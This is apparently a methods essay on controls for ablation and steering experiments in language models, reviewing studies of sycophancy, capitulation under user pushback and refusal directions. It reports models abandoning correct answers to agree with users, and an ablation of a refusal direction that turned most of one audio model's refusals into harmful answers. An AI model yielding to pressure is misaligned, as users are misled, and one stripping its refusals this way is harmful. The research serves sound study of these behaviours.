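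A fitted ablation can leave the model coherent and still affect more than the behaviour of interest. Nadaf also projected out the persona directions throughout training on bad advice, instead of only afterwards. The rate of misaligned answers was 0.0%, compared with 27.7% after ordinary training, and the answers became more coherent. Projecting out the same number of random directions made no difference. But removing the persona directions also eliminated the narrow behaviour that the training was meant to teach. This lack of specificity could not be detected with the random control, and Nadaf found it only by measuring the narrow behaviour.

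### Principal components as treatment and as control

Luo and colleagues used the principal components of a model's activations as a control. Nakamura's treatment was to remove the principal components of differences that alignment training produced. A fall in refusals after removing Nakamura's components is the result under test, whereas a fall after removing the main axes of ordinary activations would be a warning of general damage. "Ablating the top principal components" can therefore describe either the treatment or the control, depending on the study.

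Principal components of differences also depend on centring. In the four-dimensional example, the two pairs have the differences

d_1 = (0, 3, 4, 0)

d_2 = (0, 3, 0, 4)

where the second coordinate is the shared stance. Without centring, the first component is (0, 3, 2, 2)/√17, which is the mean direction, and ablating it removes the whole stance difference. Centring first subtracts the average difference, (0, 3, 2, 2), and leaves (0, 0, 2, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 2). The first component is then (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, which contains no stance at all. Ablating it turns d_1 into (0, 3, 2, 2), so the stance difference of 3 survives intact. This reverses the earlier result for activations, where centring turned the first component from the common state into the mean direction.

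In *Where Steering Signals Come From*, Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) nevertheless found that centred differences can give a useful direction. Diff-PCA, the first principal component of the centred positive-minus-negative differences, was the strongest construction method in their main steering comparison. It can work if the pairs show the behaviour to different degrees. Suppose the stance differences in the example were 1 and 9 instead of 3 and 3. Centring would then leave (0, −4, 2, −2) for the first pair, and two-thirds of that vector's squared length would lie on the stance axis. Whether Diff-PCA finds the stance therefore depends on how the strength of the stance varies between pairs. A researcher can check whether it has found the stance by comparing the component with the mean direction.

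Nakamura did not centre the differences before the ablation. Without centring, 12 to 17 axes accounted for 95% of the differences' total squared length, depending on the model, compared with 76 to 80 with centring. The leading axes therefore mostly capture a single average shift, which is largely the same for harmful and harmless requests. The first axis had a cosine of only 0.18 to 0.39 with the refusal direction, the difference between the trained model's average activations on the two kinds of request.

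Subtracting the average shift on harmless requests raised this cosine to between 0.50 and 0.86. This subtraction is the "difference-in-differences" step that Nakamura recommends for finding a direction specific to refusal. But the ablations used the axes from before that step. Removing the first axis may take away something that alignment training changed in all of the model's responses, which is another reason to measure damage on harmless requests.

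### Why equal rank does not mean equal removal

The rank of an ablation is the number of directions it removes. In Llama, 12 principal directions accounted for 95% of the shift on average, while 12 random ones would account for 12/4096, or 0.3%. Removing 95% of the shift with random directions would take about 3,890 of them and destroy nearly the whole activation, so adding more random directions can't make this control fair. Matching the removed length, as in the Chameleon experiment, avoids the problem.

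Matching rank goes back to the amnesic probing experiments on BERT. Elazar and colleagues found the directions for each grammatical property in rounds. In each round they trained new classifiers and projected out the directions those classifiers used, stopping when new classifiers did no better than guessing the most common label. The number of rounds therefore also determined how many random directions the control removed.

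BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 random directions in the test of dependency labels takes away about 96% of an activation's squared length. This explains why the random control alone cut accuracy to 12.31%. In a version where BERT could not see the word it had to predict, the procedure produced 820 directions for dependency labels, which is more than 768. The ablation and its random control therefore both removed the entire activation, and accuracy was 4.67% in each.

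In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer repeated the experiment and also tried mean projection, which removes one difference of means for each label. Their results for detailed part-of-speech tags show how much the conclusion depends on the number of directions removed.

| Removal method | Directions removed | Share random directions remove | Word accuracy, fitted | Word accuracy, random |
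|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated classifiers, original study | 585 | 76% | 12.31% | 56.47% |
| Repeated classifiers, rerun | 765 | 99.6% | 14.6% | 4.86% |
| Mean projection | 45 | 6% | 65.39% | 93.85% |

In the original study, the fitted removal did more harm than the random one, which led to the conclusion that BERT used part-of-speech information. In the rerun, the same method needed more directions to reach its stopping point, the random removal did more harm, and the conclusion no longer held. This happened because the random control had become almost equivalent to deleting the activation, not because BERT's use of part-of-speech information had changed.

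Mean projection passes the test with 45 directions and still removes nearly all of the information that a classifier can read. But the test is much easier to pass here because removing random directions has so little effect. It moved BERT's word probabilities by a KL divergence of only 0.02, compared with 1.63 for the fitted directions. Putting the correct tags back gives better evidence that mean projection removed mostly part-of-speech information. Accuracy then recovered to 96.81%, compared with 92.23% after the repeated classifiers.

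## Giving in to a user who pushes back

Language models often abandon a correct answer when a user objects to it. Even if ablating a fitted direction reduces this behaviour more than ablating a random one, the model may have become less willing to agree with users in general, not just when they push back.

In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) looked for a direction that predicts when a model will give in. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3.2-1B trivia questions, challenged each answer with one of four scripted objections, and used a language model to judge which answer the model finally committed to. When the first answer was correct, the models switched to a wrong one in 41.8% and 43.1% of episodes, respectively. Here, "flip" means such a switch, and "hold" means keeping the correct answer.

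Some questions produced both flips and holds, depending on the objection. For each such question, Aamir and Bin Adil subtracted the average hold activation from the average flip activation, both taken at the last token before the second answer. Averaging these local differences across questions gives a global mean direction for capitulation.

### Testing a direction built from few examples

AUROC measures how well the direction separates flips from holds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flip lies further along the direction than a randomly chosen hold, so chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. In a pilot with 26 flips and 26 holds from 13 questions, the direction for Qwen scored 0.81, but this analysis was circular because the direction had been fitted to the same episodes. On questions left out of the fit, it scored 0.53.

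A short calculation shows how overfitting can produce such a gap. Suppose the labels are meaningless and the activations vary equally along k axes. Each episode is part of the average used to score it, which pulls its score towards its own label. With n₁ flips and n₂ holds, the AUROC on the fitted episodes is then about

Φ(√(k(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution

With k = 17, this gives 0.79 for the pilot and 0.62 for the full sample of 143 flips and 212 holds, the same values that Aamir and Bin Adil report for the layer they selected. The value of k was chosen to fit the pilot, but that did not guarantee a match with the full sample. Meaningless labels could therefore explain nearly all of the apparent success.

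To guard against this, they set a validation gate before testing. The AUROC on left-out questions had to be at least 0.70 and at least two standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels. They left out whole questions because episodes about the same question share most of their text. For the shuffled labels, they permuted flips and holds within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure each time.

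Both models failed, although Qwen's score of 0.582 was just above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.574. Llama scored 0.548, below its threshold of 0.581. A positive control used the same code to find a direction separating prompts with an objection from prompts without one, and it scored 1.000 in both models. This rules out a broken procedure, but the control is easy because the two kinds of prompt contain different text, so it doesn't show how reliably the procedure would find a weak direction.

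The failed gate is evidence against a usable global direction in these two models at that token, but not against local ones. The gate tests whether a direction fitted on other questions carries over to a left-out question, so it would also fail if each question had its own capitulation direction.

### Ablation in larger models

Aamir and Bin Adil's first study has no ablation because they had decided to run one only if a direction passed the gate. Their follow-up, *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, covers eight models, with 568 questions and five wordings of each kind of objection. They ablated the direction in three of the models, using questions they had set aside for the ablation.

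| Model | AUROC on left-out questions | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate | Change in flip rate after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.678 | 0.686 | Failed | – |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 0.580 | Failed | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.617 | 0.572 | Failed | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 0.574 | Passed | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.720 | 0.618 | Passed | Not run |
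| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.569 | 0.559 | Failed | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.655 | 0.603 | Failed | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 0.602 | Passed | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |

In Qwen-7B, the ablation lowered the flip rate from 17.8% to 13.0%, a relative reduction of about 27%, so most of the behaviour remained. In Llama-8B, the ablation had no clear effect, even though the model's direction had passed the gate. Qwen-14B's direction also passed, but its ablation was postponed because of a spending limit.

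They conclude that how far a direction's AUROC exceeds the 0.70 threshold predicts whether ablating it will matter. Three ablations in three different models are thin evidence for this. The estimated effects also don't rise steadily with AUROC, since the direction that missed the threshold had a slightly larger effect of the expected sign than the one that barely passed.

The direction may also capture the wording of the objection as well as capitulation. The model saw each kind of objection once per question, so a flip and a hold on the same question always followed different kinds of objection, and the difference between them includes that wording. A separate direction was fitted within each kind of objection to check how much this matters. In Qwen-7B, the cosines between these directions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50, so they share something besides the wording of one kind of objection but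 are far from identical.

### A failed direction as a negative control

The ablation in Qwen-1.5B was a negative control. The ablated direction had failed the gate, so a clear change in the flip rate would probably have meant that the procedure was disturbing the model in some general way. The authors had predicted in their first study that ablating a failed direction would have no effect.

A failed direction is a more demanding control than a random one because it comes from the same activations by the same method, which makes it much better matched to a fitted direction. Even with meaningless labels, a difference between two averages tends to point along the axes where activations vary most. If activations vary equally along k axes, such a direction captures about 1/k of their variation. With the pilot's estimate of k = 17, this would be about 6%, roughly 90 times the share that a random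 direction captures in this model.

The interval for Qwen-1.5B is −5.9 to +2.1 points, which includes a drop as large as the one in Qwen-7B. The two effects differ by 2.7 points, with an interval of about −8 to +3 if the estimates are treated as independent. The study therefore doesn't establish that ablating the successful direction had a larger effect than ablating the failed one. The contrast with Llama-8B is clearer, at 6.2 points with an interval of about −11 to −1.

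The control also came from a different model, Qwen-1.5B. Ablating a failed direction there can't show how sensitive Qwen-7B is to a disturbance of similar size, and the study has no random-direction arm in Qwen-7B. A better control would be a scrambled-label ablation like Eftekharizadeh's, run in Qwen-7B with flips and holds shuffled within each question and the retained alignment reported. A failed direction needs the same alignment check, because the one in Qwen-1.5B beat its shuffled-label threshold and so may contain some of the signal it is supposed to lack.

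### The same code and the same questions

Ablating a direction requires software that can edit activations while the model runs. Ordinary generation used a faster program, but the two programs often continued the same text differently, even though both always chose the most probable token. Both arms of each ablation were therefore generated with the editing software, and the only difference between them was whether the edit was active.

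The results for Llama-8B show why the baseline and ablated runs should use the same software. With the editing software, the model fell into repetition loops in 13% of episodes, compared with under 1% in the faster program. If the baseline had come from the faster program, these loops would have looked like damage from the ablation. With the same software in both arms, each arm had 94 episodes with loops, so the loops could not favour either one. They still make the test less representative of the model's normal behaviour.

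Ablation also affects the model's first answer. This can lower the flip rate without making the model less likely to give in, because the rate covers only questions that the model initially answered correctly. Suppose the model gets 100 questions right without ablation, 80 with high confidence and 20 with low confidence. It flips on 10% of the 80 and 50% of the 20, for an overall rate of 18%. If ablation makes it get those 20 wrong from the start, the flip rate falls to 10%, although the model still flips on 10% of the other 80, as before.

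The paper avoided this error by comparing the arms only on questions that the model answered correctly in both, which left 150 questions for Qwen-7B. This restriction excludes any question where the ablation made the model's first answer wrong. A study that uses it should also report first-answer accuracy in each arm, so that readers can see how much the ablation reduced it.

### Measurement errors as large as the effect

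The ablation effect in Qwen-7B is less than five percentage points, and some technical choices can change more labels than that. Rerunning one model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers changed the label of about 10% of episodes. If those changes went equally both ways, they would mostly add noise. But if the fitted and control arms ran at different precisions, the difference in precision could look like an effect of the fitted direction.

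A model can also stop flipping without holding its answer, for example by withdrawing it and giving no other, which counts separately as abandonment. In Qwen-1.5B, the odds of a flip under an emotional objection were 0.41 times those under simple doubt, but counting abandonment as well reversed the comparison, raising the ratio to 1.47. In the Qwen-7B ablation, abandonment fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model didn't avoid flips by withdrawing more answers.

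Many replies that look like abandonment are reactions to the objection itself. For instance, when a user said that friends disagreed, some models replied that they had no friends. Such replies made up 50% to 99% of the episodes first labelled as abandonment, depending on the model. A control direction that changed how a model reacts to talk of friends could therefore appear to change its firmness.

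The shuffled-label threshold can fail too. In a search of individual attention heads for a capitulation direction, the best head in Qwen-7B had an AUROC of 0.840. This was better than chance, because the best of all 784 heads scored no more than 0.821 in 95% of shuffles. Yet the head failed the gate, because the average plus two standard deviations of its shuffled scores was 0.924. Those scores included extreme values that inflated the standard deviation. Ranking a result among the control draws avoids this problem, both for AUROC scores and for the effects of control ablations.

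### Less yielding or less updating

The ablation made Qwen-7B keep more of its correct answers, but the study doesn't report the effect on wrong answers. Without ablation, pushback led the model to correct 19.4% of its wrong answers and give up 18.3% of its correct ones. If ablation reduced both rates by 27%, the model would correct only about 14% of its errors, so it would change its answers less often but not necessarily be more accurate.

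Different accounts of what the direction encodes make different predictions about such outcomes:

| What the ablated direction encodes | Giving up a correct answer under pressure | Correcting a wrong answer when shown evidence | Agreeing with a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yielding to pressure | Falls | No change | No change |
| Changing an answer | Falls | Falls | No change |
| Agreeing with the user | Falls | Falls | Falls |

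All three accounts predict the same result in the first column, the only one the ablation study measured. Ablating a random direction would leave all three outcomes nearly unchanged, so ablating any of the three directions could have a larger effect.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured the first two outcomes separately. In one condition the user merely insisted on a wrong answer, and in the other the model received a note with evidence for the correct one. The paper mainly used further training, not ablation. Training Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure on a fact-checking task lowered its yielding rate by 32.9 points, but also lowered by about 50 points the rate at which evidence corrected its errors. This kind of training reduced yielding in all 12 combinations of three models and four datasets, and in 9 of them it made the model less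 responsive to evidence in at least one format.

Yielding to pushback and updating on evidence don't always change in the same direction. On questions about little-known people and things, the same kind of training made Llama-3.1-8B yield 41.9 points less often and accept evidence about 10 points more often. Ma and colleagues also found that the steering directions for yielding and updating point partly the same way. Ablating one direction could therefore weaken both behaviours, by amounts that depend on the model and the task, so a study has to measure both.

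### Agreement with true statements

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) tested the third outcome by steering Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The study presents both sides of each topic in separate conversations. In one, the user says that cats are better pets than dogs, and in the other that dogs are better. A model that agrees with both is following the user. On topics with a known answer, such as the shape of the Earth, one of the two statements is true, so an intervention that suppresses agreement in general would also make the model agree less with the true statement.

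Buchan subtracted the average activation before agreement from the average before disagreement and added the result at layer 8. Agreement fell by 89% on topics where the model had agreed with both sides, and by 20% on well-established true statements. A test that used only their false counterparts would have missed the 20% drop, because the model already almost never agreed with those.

The direction reduced sycophantic agreement much more than agreement with facts. Among statements that the model had accepted about equally often before steering, Buchan found that the reductions differed by 74.6 percentage points, compared with only 7.3 points for a random direction. The fitted direction therefore passes a random-direction control, even though it also reduces the model's agreement that the Earth is round.

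How much steering reduces factual agreement depends on the prompt. At half the strength, agreement with three true statements dropped from 100% to 97% when the prompt told the model to answer as a friend, but to 70% when it gave the model no role. These figures come from only about 30 responses each, but they suggest that testing a single prompt format could miss most of the side effect.

Buchan also compared two groups of the model's activations, one from agreement on sycophantic topics and the other from agreement with true statements. For each group, Buchan found the ten axes along which the activations varied most, then measured the overlap between the two sets of axes using Grassmann similarity, which is 1 if they span the same space and 0 if the spaces are at right angles. The similarity was 0.15, compared with an average of 0.32 when the activations were divided at random.

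This suggests that the model represents the two kinds of agreement differently, but the groups also differ in topic. One covers pets, seasons and drinks, and the other vaccines, evolution and the Moon landing. A random split of the activations spreads every topic over both halves, which would raise the similarity even if the model had only one kind of agreement. A split by topic, without regard to the kind of agreement, would be a fairer comparison.

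About 31% of the steering direction's squared length lay in the space of the sycophantic axes and 33% in that of the factual ones. These similar overlaps can't explain why steering affected sycophantic agreement more, and Buchan suggests that the difference arises later, as the model writes its answer. Both overlaps are also large, since a random direction would have only about 0.2% of its squared length in either space. Ablating the steering direction would probably affect both kinds of agreement, although Buchan did not test this.

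### Evidence for separate directions

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) reach a more favourable conclusion. They fitted one direction for agreeing with false claims and another for agreeing with true ones, using only questions whose answers the model knew. The cosine similarity between the two directions was about 0.99 in the early layers of Qwen3-30B but fell to about 0.07 by layer 25. Buchan's direction came from an early layer of another model and combined all kinds of agreement, so either difference could explain why it was less specific.

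Steering with the direction for false claims changed agreement with false claims by an average of 16.6 points across layers and changed the other behaviours by at most about 1 point. However, the other behaviours had little room to change, because before steering the model agreed with every true claim and almost no false ones. Adding a general agreement direction would therefore have raised only agreement with false claims, and subtracting it would have lowered only agreement with true ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered in these two ways, so their main test can't rule out a single direction for agreement.

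Their test on TruthfulQA is more convincing. The model initially agreed with false claims in 49.8% of its answers and with true ones in 6.2%, so both rates had room to rise or fall. The intended effect was still 4.5 times the side effect for the sycophantic direction and 2.9 times for the genuine one. Steering can therefore separate the two kinds of agreement, at least partly. Whether an ablated direction separates them depends on how the researcher built it, and a comparison with random directions would not show whether it does.

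### When the user is right

Luo and colleagues applied the same idea to their direction for resisting sycophancy. They took 64 science facts and wrote two mirrored prompts for each, one in which the user was wrong and one in which the user was right. They steered Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite and scored the correct answer both as a choice between complete responses and as a continuation of the text, giving four combinations of model and score.

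When the user was wrong, steering raised the score of the correct answer in all four combinations. A study with only these prompts would have reported four successes. When the user was right, the score rose only in one combination, the choice score for Qwen, and fell by 0.13 to 0.29 in the other three. Luo and colleagues had set 0.10 as the largest acceptable fall. They interpret the three failures as consistent with a tendency to oppose the user whether or not the user is right.

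The one combination that succeeded improved the score but did not make the model more accurate. When the user was wrong, Qwen chose the correct response for 51 of the 64 facts before steering and 50 afterwards. The fitted direction in that combination passed both the mirrored test and the random-direction control, where it beat all 320 random directions.

Three people rated the models' free-form answers. Steering raised DeepSeek's rate of correct statements by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not lower it when the user was right. Qwen improved by only 2 points, which was not a reliable gain. DeepSeek thus passed the mirrored test on its written answers, although it had failed on both scores. The same intervention can therefore look like general opposition on one measure and factual correction on another.

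A study of local stance directions has to test the opposite stance on the same content. Suppose that ablating the local direction from "Is chess a sport?" makes the model less likely to agree with a user who says that chess is a sport. The researcher should then apply the same ablation when a user says that it isn't. If the direction represents the view that chess is a sport, ablating it should not make the model less likely to agree with the second user. If agreement falls in both conversations, the ablation has probably removed a tendency to agree, even if ablating each random direction left both answers unchanged.

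## What a fair comparison requires

Studies of stance directions differ in which controls they ran and in whether they removed a direction or added one. *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models* (Foo and Lee, 2026) includes two checks that most of the others lack. Foo and Lee tested refusal in five models that connect a speech component to a text language model. At each layer they tested, they subtracted the average activation for benign spoken requests from the average for harmful ones, and ablated the resulting direction. They measured the refusal margin, which is the log-odds of starting the answer with a word like "Sorry" rather than "Sure". In Qwen2.5-Omni, ablating the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin by 7.10.

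| Study | Intervention | Directions tested | Disturbance matched by | Control draws | Scored items kept out of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong | Ablation | Local, global mean, random | Nothing | 1 random per run | Yes for the global mean, no for local |
| Davide and Collovà | Ablation | One word per prompt, other words, general probe direction, random | Nothing | 1 random | Yes |
| *From Behavior to Mechanism* | Ablation, steering | Global mean, random (ablation only) | Nothing | 1 random per half | Yes |
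| Nakamura | Ablation | Principal components of training differences, random | Number of directions | No range across draws given | Yes |
| Aamir and Bin Adil | None, because no direction passed the gate | Global mean | – | 20 label shuffles, for prediction only | Yes, by question |
| *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* | Ablation | Global mean, failed direction in another model | Nothing | 1 failed direction | Yes, by question |
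| Foo and Lee | Ablation, steering | Global mean, random, benign minus benign | Nothing | 2 to 32 random, 8 benign | Yes in four of five models, by kind of harm |
| Luo and colleagues | Steering | Global mean, random, PCA, sign-randomised | KL divergence | 320 per family | Yes |

None of these studies ablates local, global mean, random and PCA directions on the same items. Armstrong comes closest but does not test PCA directions. Luo and colleagues do, but they add vectors rather than ablate directions, and they test no local direction. None of the ablation studies in the table matches the size of the disturbance across directions. The Chameleon experiment does so for a fitted axis and 20 random directions, but it concerns visual reasoning, not a stance.

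### Setting up the arms

Every arm should use the same items, layers and tokens. Foo and Lee found that ablating the fitted direction at layer 8 alone lowered the refusal margin by 0.10, while ablating each layer's own direction at layers 8 to 15 together lowered it by 6.01. Layer 15 has a large effect by itself, which explains part of the gap. If one arm had covered a single layer and another all eight, the gap would have looked like a difference between directions.

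Every arm should use the same rule to set the reference value v, such as the average of h·u over ordinary text. The value of v will still differ between arms, because activations have different projections onto different directions. All arms should also leave the first token unedited, since editing it caused most of the general damage in Armstrong's models.

The next step is to fit every direction on text that the study does not score. The local direction comes from a paraphrase, the global mean from pairs about other subjects, and the PCA axes from unrelated text. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent whether an answer is correct, Cho, Wu and colleagues never put the same question in both the training and the test data. Foo and Lee were stricter and held out four whole kinds of harm, including fraud and computer crime. A stance study could leave every question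 about sport out of the fitting data when it scores the chess question.

Each control should be built the same way as the direction it tests. Foo and Lee made eight control directions by fitting the difference between two groups of benign requests. Ablating these changed the refusal margin by 0.47 on average and by 1.89 at most, whereas ablating random directions changed it by no more than 0.02. A direction fitted without contrasting harmful and benign requests can therefore have over 20 times the effect of a random one, because it comes from real activations.

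The fitted direction's effect of 7.10 is well above those of all eight controls, but the wording of the requests contributed to it. The harmful requests were natural commands, while the benign ones came from templates. When Foo and Lee refitted the direction with naturally worded benign requests, its effect fell to 1.79, slightly less than the largest control effect. The two figures come from separate analyses, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better matched contrast pairs could remove much of a direction's apparent advantage. Foo and Lee describe their direction as linked to refusal rather than specific to harmfulness.

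The equivalent control for a local direction is the difference from a single pair about another subject. For a global mean, the control is a sign-randomised direction, reported with how much it still aligns with that mean.

### Matching disturbance at several strengths

Full ablation gives only one measurement per arm. A researcher can obtain a curve by removing part of the component:

h′ = h − α(h·u − v)u

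With α = 0 nothing changes, and α = 1 is full ablation. The matched control makes a change in another direction c:

h′ = h − β(h·u − v)c

With β = α, the two changes have the same length. To match their disturbance instead, the researcher adjusts β, without looking at the stance results, until both changes produce the same KL divergence on unrelated yes/no questions. Plotting the stance effect against the KL divergence shows whether u has a larger effect than c at the same disturbance.

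Testing one steering strength isn't enough, because a direction can look more or less selective depending on the strength. In Buchan's steering results, the model agreed with 33% of sycophantic statements and 78% of well-established facts at strength 1. At strength 2, the figures were 9% and 72%, so the gap grew from about 44 points to 63. At strength 4, fewer than 68% of the responses were valid.

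A curve is also less informative without a control at each strength. *From Behavior to Mechanism* steered Llama at seven strengths, and the share of clarifying questions rose steadily from 0% to 86%. That is good evidence that the behaviour responds to the direction, but the sweep included no random vectors, so it can't show how much of the change a random push of the same size would have caused. Ahmad and colleagues' analysis is a useful example. They fitted straight lines to responses at six doses, which shows whether the effect grows in proportion to the dose.

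If full ablation eliminates the stance in two arms, they look equal at α = 1, but the curve may show that one has a much larger effect at α = 0.5.

Foo and Lee also rescaled each ablated activation to its original length, so that a shorter activation could not cause the effect. Rescaling slightly enlarges everything that remains, including any stance information along other directions, so a study that rescales in one arm should do so in all of them.

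### Draws, pairing and outcomes

Luo and colleagues needed about 300 draws per family because they corrected for testing three families. The correction was unnecessary because they required the fitted direction to beat all three, and requiring every test to succeed can't produce more false positives than a single test does. Without the correction, 100 draws per family would have been enough for their threshold of 0.01, since the smallest possible p-value would be 1/101, or about 0.0099.

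Local controls also reduce the error from sampling random directions. When all items share the same B directions, the variation τ between them adds τ²/B to the squared error, as in the earlier formula. If each of N items gets its own B independent draws, this term falls to about τ²/(NB). A few draws per item can then give a precise average, but the smallest possible p-value is still 1/(B + 1).

Every item should be tested in every arm, so that the researcher can subtract one arm's result from another's on the same item. The researcher should then estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions or subjects, because items on the same question are not independent. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* resampled questions 2,000 times, keeping all five conversations for each question together, and Armstrong resampled entities.

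The two sides of a paired comparison must also cover the same questions and count the same outcome. In the capitulation study, Qwen2.5-14B had overall rates of 19.5% under emotional objections and 18.8% under simple doubt. Yet of 339 paired questions, 33 produced a flip only under simple doubt and 10 only under an emotional objection, which makes the rate under simple doubt 6.8 points higher. The overall rates and the paired counts would show the same difference if they covered the same questions and counted the same outcome, so at least one of these must have differed. For example, only one of the comparisons may have included withdrawn answers.

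A fair comparison should measure both agreement with the opposite view and what the model writes. Log-odds can change a lot without changing the answer. In Foo and Lee's study, ablation lowered the refusal margin by 7.10 in Qwen2.5-Omni and by 6.03 in DeSTA2.5. It turned 75% of Qwen's refusals into harmful answers, but none of DeSTA's.

### The quantity to report

Let S_i be the stance score of item i without ablation, and S_i(u) the score after ablating u. The drop is

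D_i(u) = S_i − S_i(u)

If item i has a stance direction u_i and matched controls c_i1 to c_iB, the study should report

E = average over items of [ D_i(u_i) − (1/B) Σ_b D_i(c_ib) ]

E is the effect of the stance direction minus the effect of its matched control. The baseline score S_i cancels out, so it doesn't affect E, but it shows how large E is relative to the original stance. If some items start with a negative gap, as in Armstrong's study, the researcher multiplies those items' scores by −1 so that a shrinking gap always counts as a drop.

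The meaning of E depends on the control. With a matched random direction, a positive E shows that ablating the stance direction has a larger effect than a disturbance of the same size. Showing that the direction is specific to one example requires a different control, and a difference taken from another example isn't quite enough. In the three-axis example with chess and tomatoes, ablating the paraphrase direction left 24% of the shared stance difference, while ablating the tomato direction left 47%. E would therefore be positive even if the model used only the shared axis.

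Removing the shared direction g in both arms solves this problem. The researcher takes the part of each direction at right angles to g:

e_i = u_i − (u_i·g)g, scaled to length one

Both arms ablate g. One also ablates e_i, the remainder from the paraphrase, and the other ablates the remainder from another example. In the same three-axis example, both arms remove the shared difference. Ablating the paraphrase remainder also removes half of the chess-specific stance difference, while ablating the tomato remainder removes none of it. A positive E between the two arms is evidence that something specific to the chess question matters.

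### Doing nothing and putting the component back

A fair ablation study requires checking that the editing software doesn't itself change the model's output. Foo and Lee ran the model with the editing code in place but had it return every activation unchanged, and they used this run as the baseline for all their ablations. Any difference between this run's output and the ordinary model's comes from the code, not from any direction. This check would expose the repetition loops that editing software caused in Llama-3.1-8B.

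The opposite fault is an ablation that has no lasting effect on the activation. Foo and Lee ablated a direction inside the speech encoder and found no change in refusal. They treat this null result as uninformative because only 2% to 3% of the change made by the ablation remained after the encoder's last processing steps. Researchers can detect this problem by measuring how much the ablation changes the activation passed to the next part of the model.

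Their second check puts the removed component back. They recorded each prompt's component along the layer 16 direction at the last prompt token, ablated the direction, then added the recorded component back and calculated

recovery = (G_restored − G_ablated) / (G_baseline − G_ablated)

where G is the refusal margin. Ablation had lowered the average margin from 6.85 to −0.25. Restoring the component recovered 0.950 of the loss, compared with 0.000 for a component along a random direction. The loss therefore came from the missing component and not from a side effect of the editing, such as stretching the activation. They added the last token's value at every token, so the values that the other tokens had originally seem to matter little.

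Restoration can't show what the component encodes. At the last token, subtracting a vector and adding it back almost reproduces the original activation, so high recovery is nearly guaranteed there. Recovery would also be high for a direction that the model needs for everything. For example, zeroing four large values ruined LLaMA2-7B's predictions, and putting them back would repair the model, but that wouldn't show that they represent stance. Restoration also can't show where the model computes the behaviour. Foo and Lee claim only to show where the refusal margin depends on the direction.

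The check is more informative if the restored value comes from a different prompt, called the donor. After ablating the chess direction, the researcher sets the component to its value from a paraphrase of the question that the model answered Yes, then repeats the test with a paraphrase that it answered No. If the model's stance follows the donor's answer, the component carries information that distinguishes the two answers, although that information could still be just the answer word. With or without a donor, recovery should be calculated as a ratio of averages, because dividing item by item gives extreme values wherever the ablation had little effect.

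### An invented example with 200 items

A hypothetical study uses 200 views, five on each of 40 topics. It measures how often a model agrees with a user who states the view and how often it agrees with a user who states the opposite. All controls except the ordinary random ablation have the same KL divergence as the local arm on unrelated questions.

| Direction ablated | Agrees with the view | Agrees with the opposite view |
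|---|---|---|
| None (do-nothing run) | 80% | 40% |
| Local, from a paraphrase | 35% | 22% |
| Global mean | 42% | 21% |
| From another example | 55% | 29% |
| Sign-randomised | 62% | 32% |
| PCA, from unrelated text | 68% | 35% |
| Random, matched | 72% | 36% |
| Random, ordinary ablation | 79% | 40% |
| Global mean and the paraphrase's remainder | 36% | 21% |
| Global mean and another example's remainder | 41% | 21% |

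Ablating the local direction lowers agreement by 45 points, compared with 1 point for an ordinary random ablation and 8 points for the matched random control. E is measured against the matched control, so it is 45 − 8 = 37 points. General disturbance therefore doesn't explain most of the drop.

Ablating the local direction lowers agreement by 7 points more than ablating the global mean. If the model agreed only under the global ablation on 34 of the 200 items and only under the local one on 20, and the items were independent, the 95% interval for this difference would run from about 0 to 14 points. If the model responds similarly to items on the same subject, and this doubles the variance, the interval widens to −3 to 17. The two remainder arms differ by 5 points. If the corresponding counts were 25 and 15, the same doubling would give an interval of −4 to 14. With the doubled variance, both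 intervals include zero, so the study hasn't shown that anything specific to a single view matters.

The local ablation also reduces agreement with the opposite view. After subtracting the effect of the matched random control, it removes 37 of 80 points (46%) for the view and 14 of 40 (35%) for its opposite. If the direction represented the view itself, agreement with the opposite shouldn't fall. The results fit a direction that the model uses across subjects, largely to agree with whoever is speaking.

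### Interpreting four patterns of results

If the local direction has a larger effect than both the global mean and a random direction, the model may have a stance direction specific to each example, the local direction may also carry topic or wording, or the global mean may come from too few pairs. If the researcher fitted the local direction on the same text used for scoring, the fitting alone may account for part of its advantage. The two remainder arms test whether anything specific to the example matters. Content-matched controls, such as a difference between two inputs with the same stance, then test whether that example-specific part is wording.

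If the local direction and the global mean have equal effects, and both exceed a matched random direction, a shared axis is enough to explain the result. Armstrong found something close to this, but he ablated the two at different tokens and layers. The shared axis may represent a stance, a preference for the word "Yes" or general agreement with users. Scoring the opposite view tests for general agreement, and questions where agreeing requires the answer "No" test for the word preference. To show that the effects are equal, the interval for their difference should exclude any gap the researcher would consider important, and the effects should remain equal at strengths where neither ablation has eliminated the stance.

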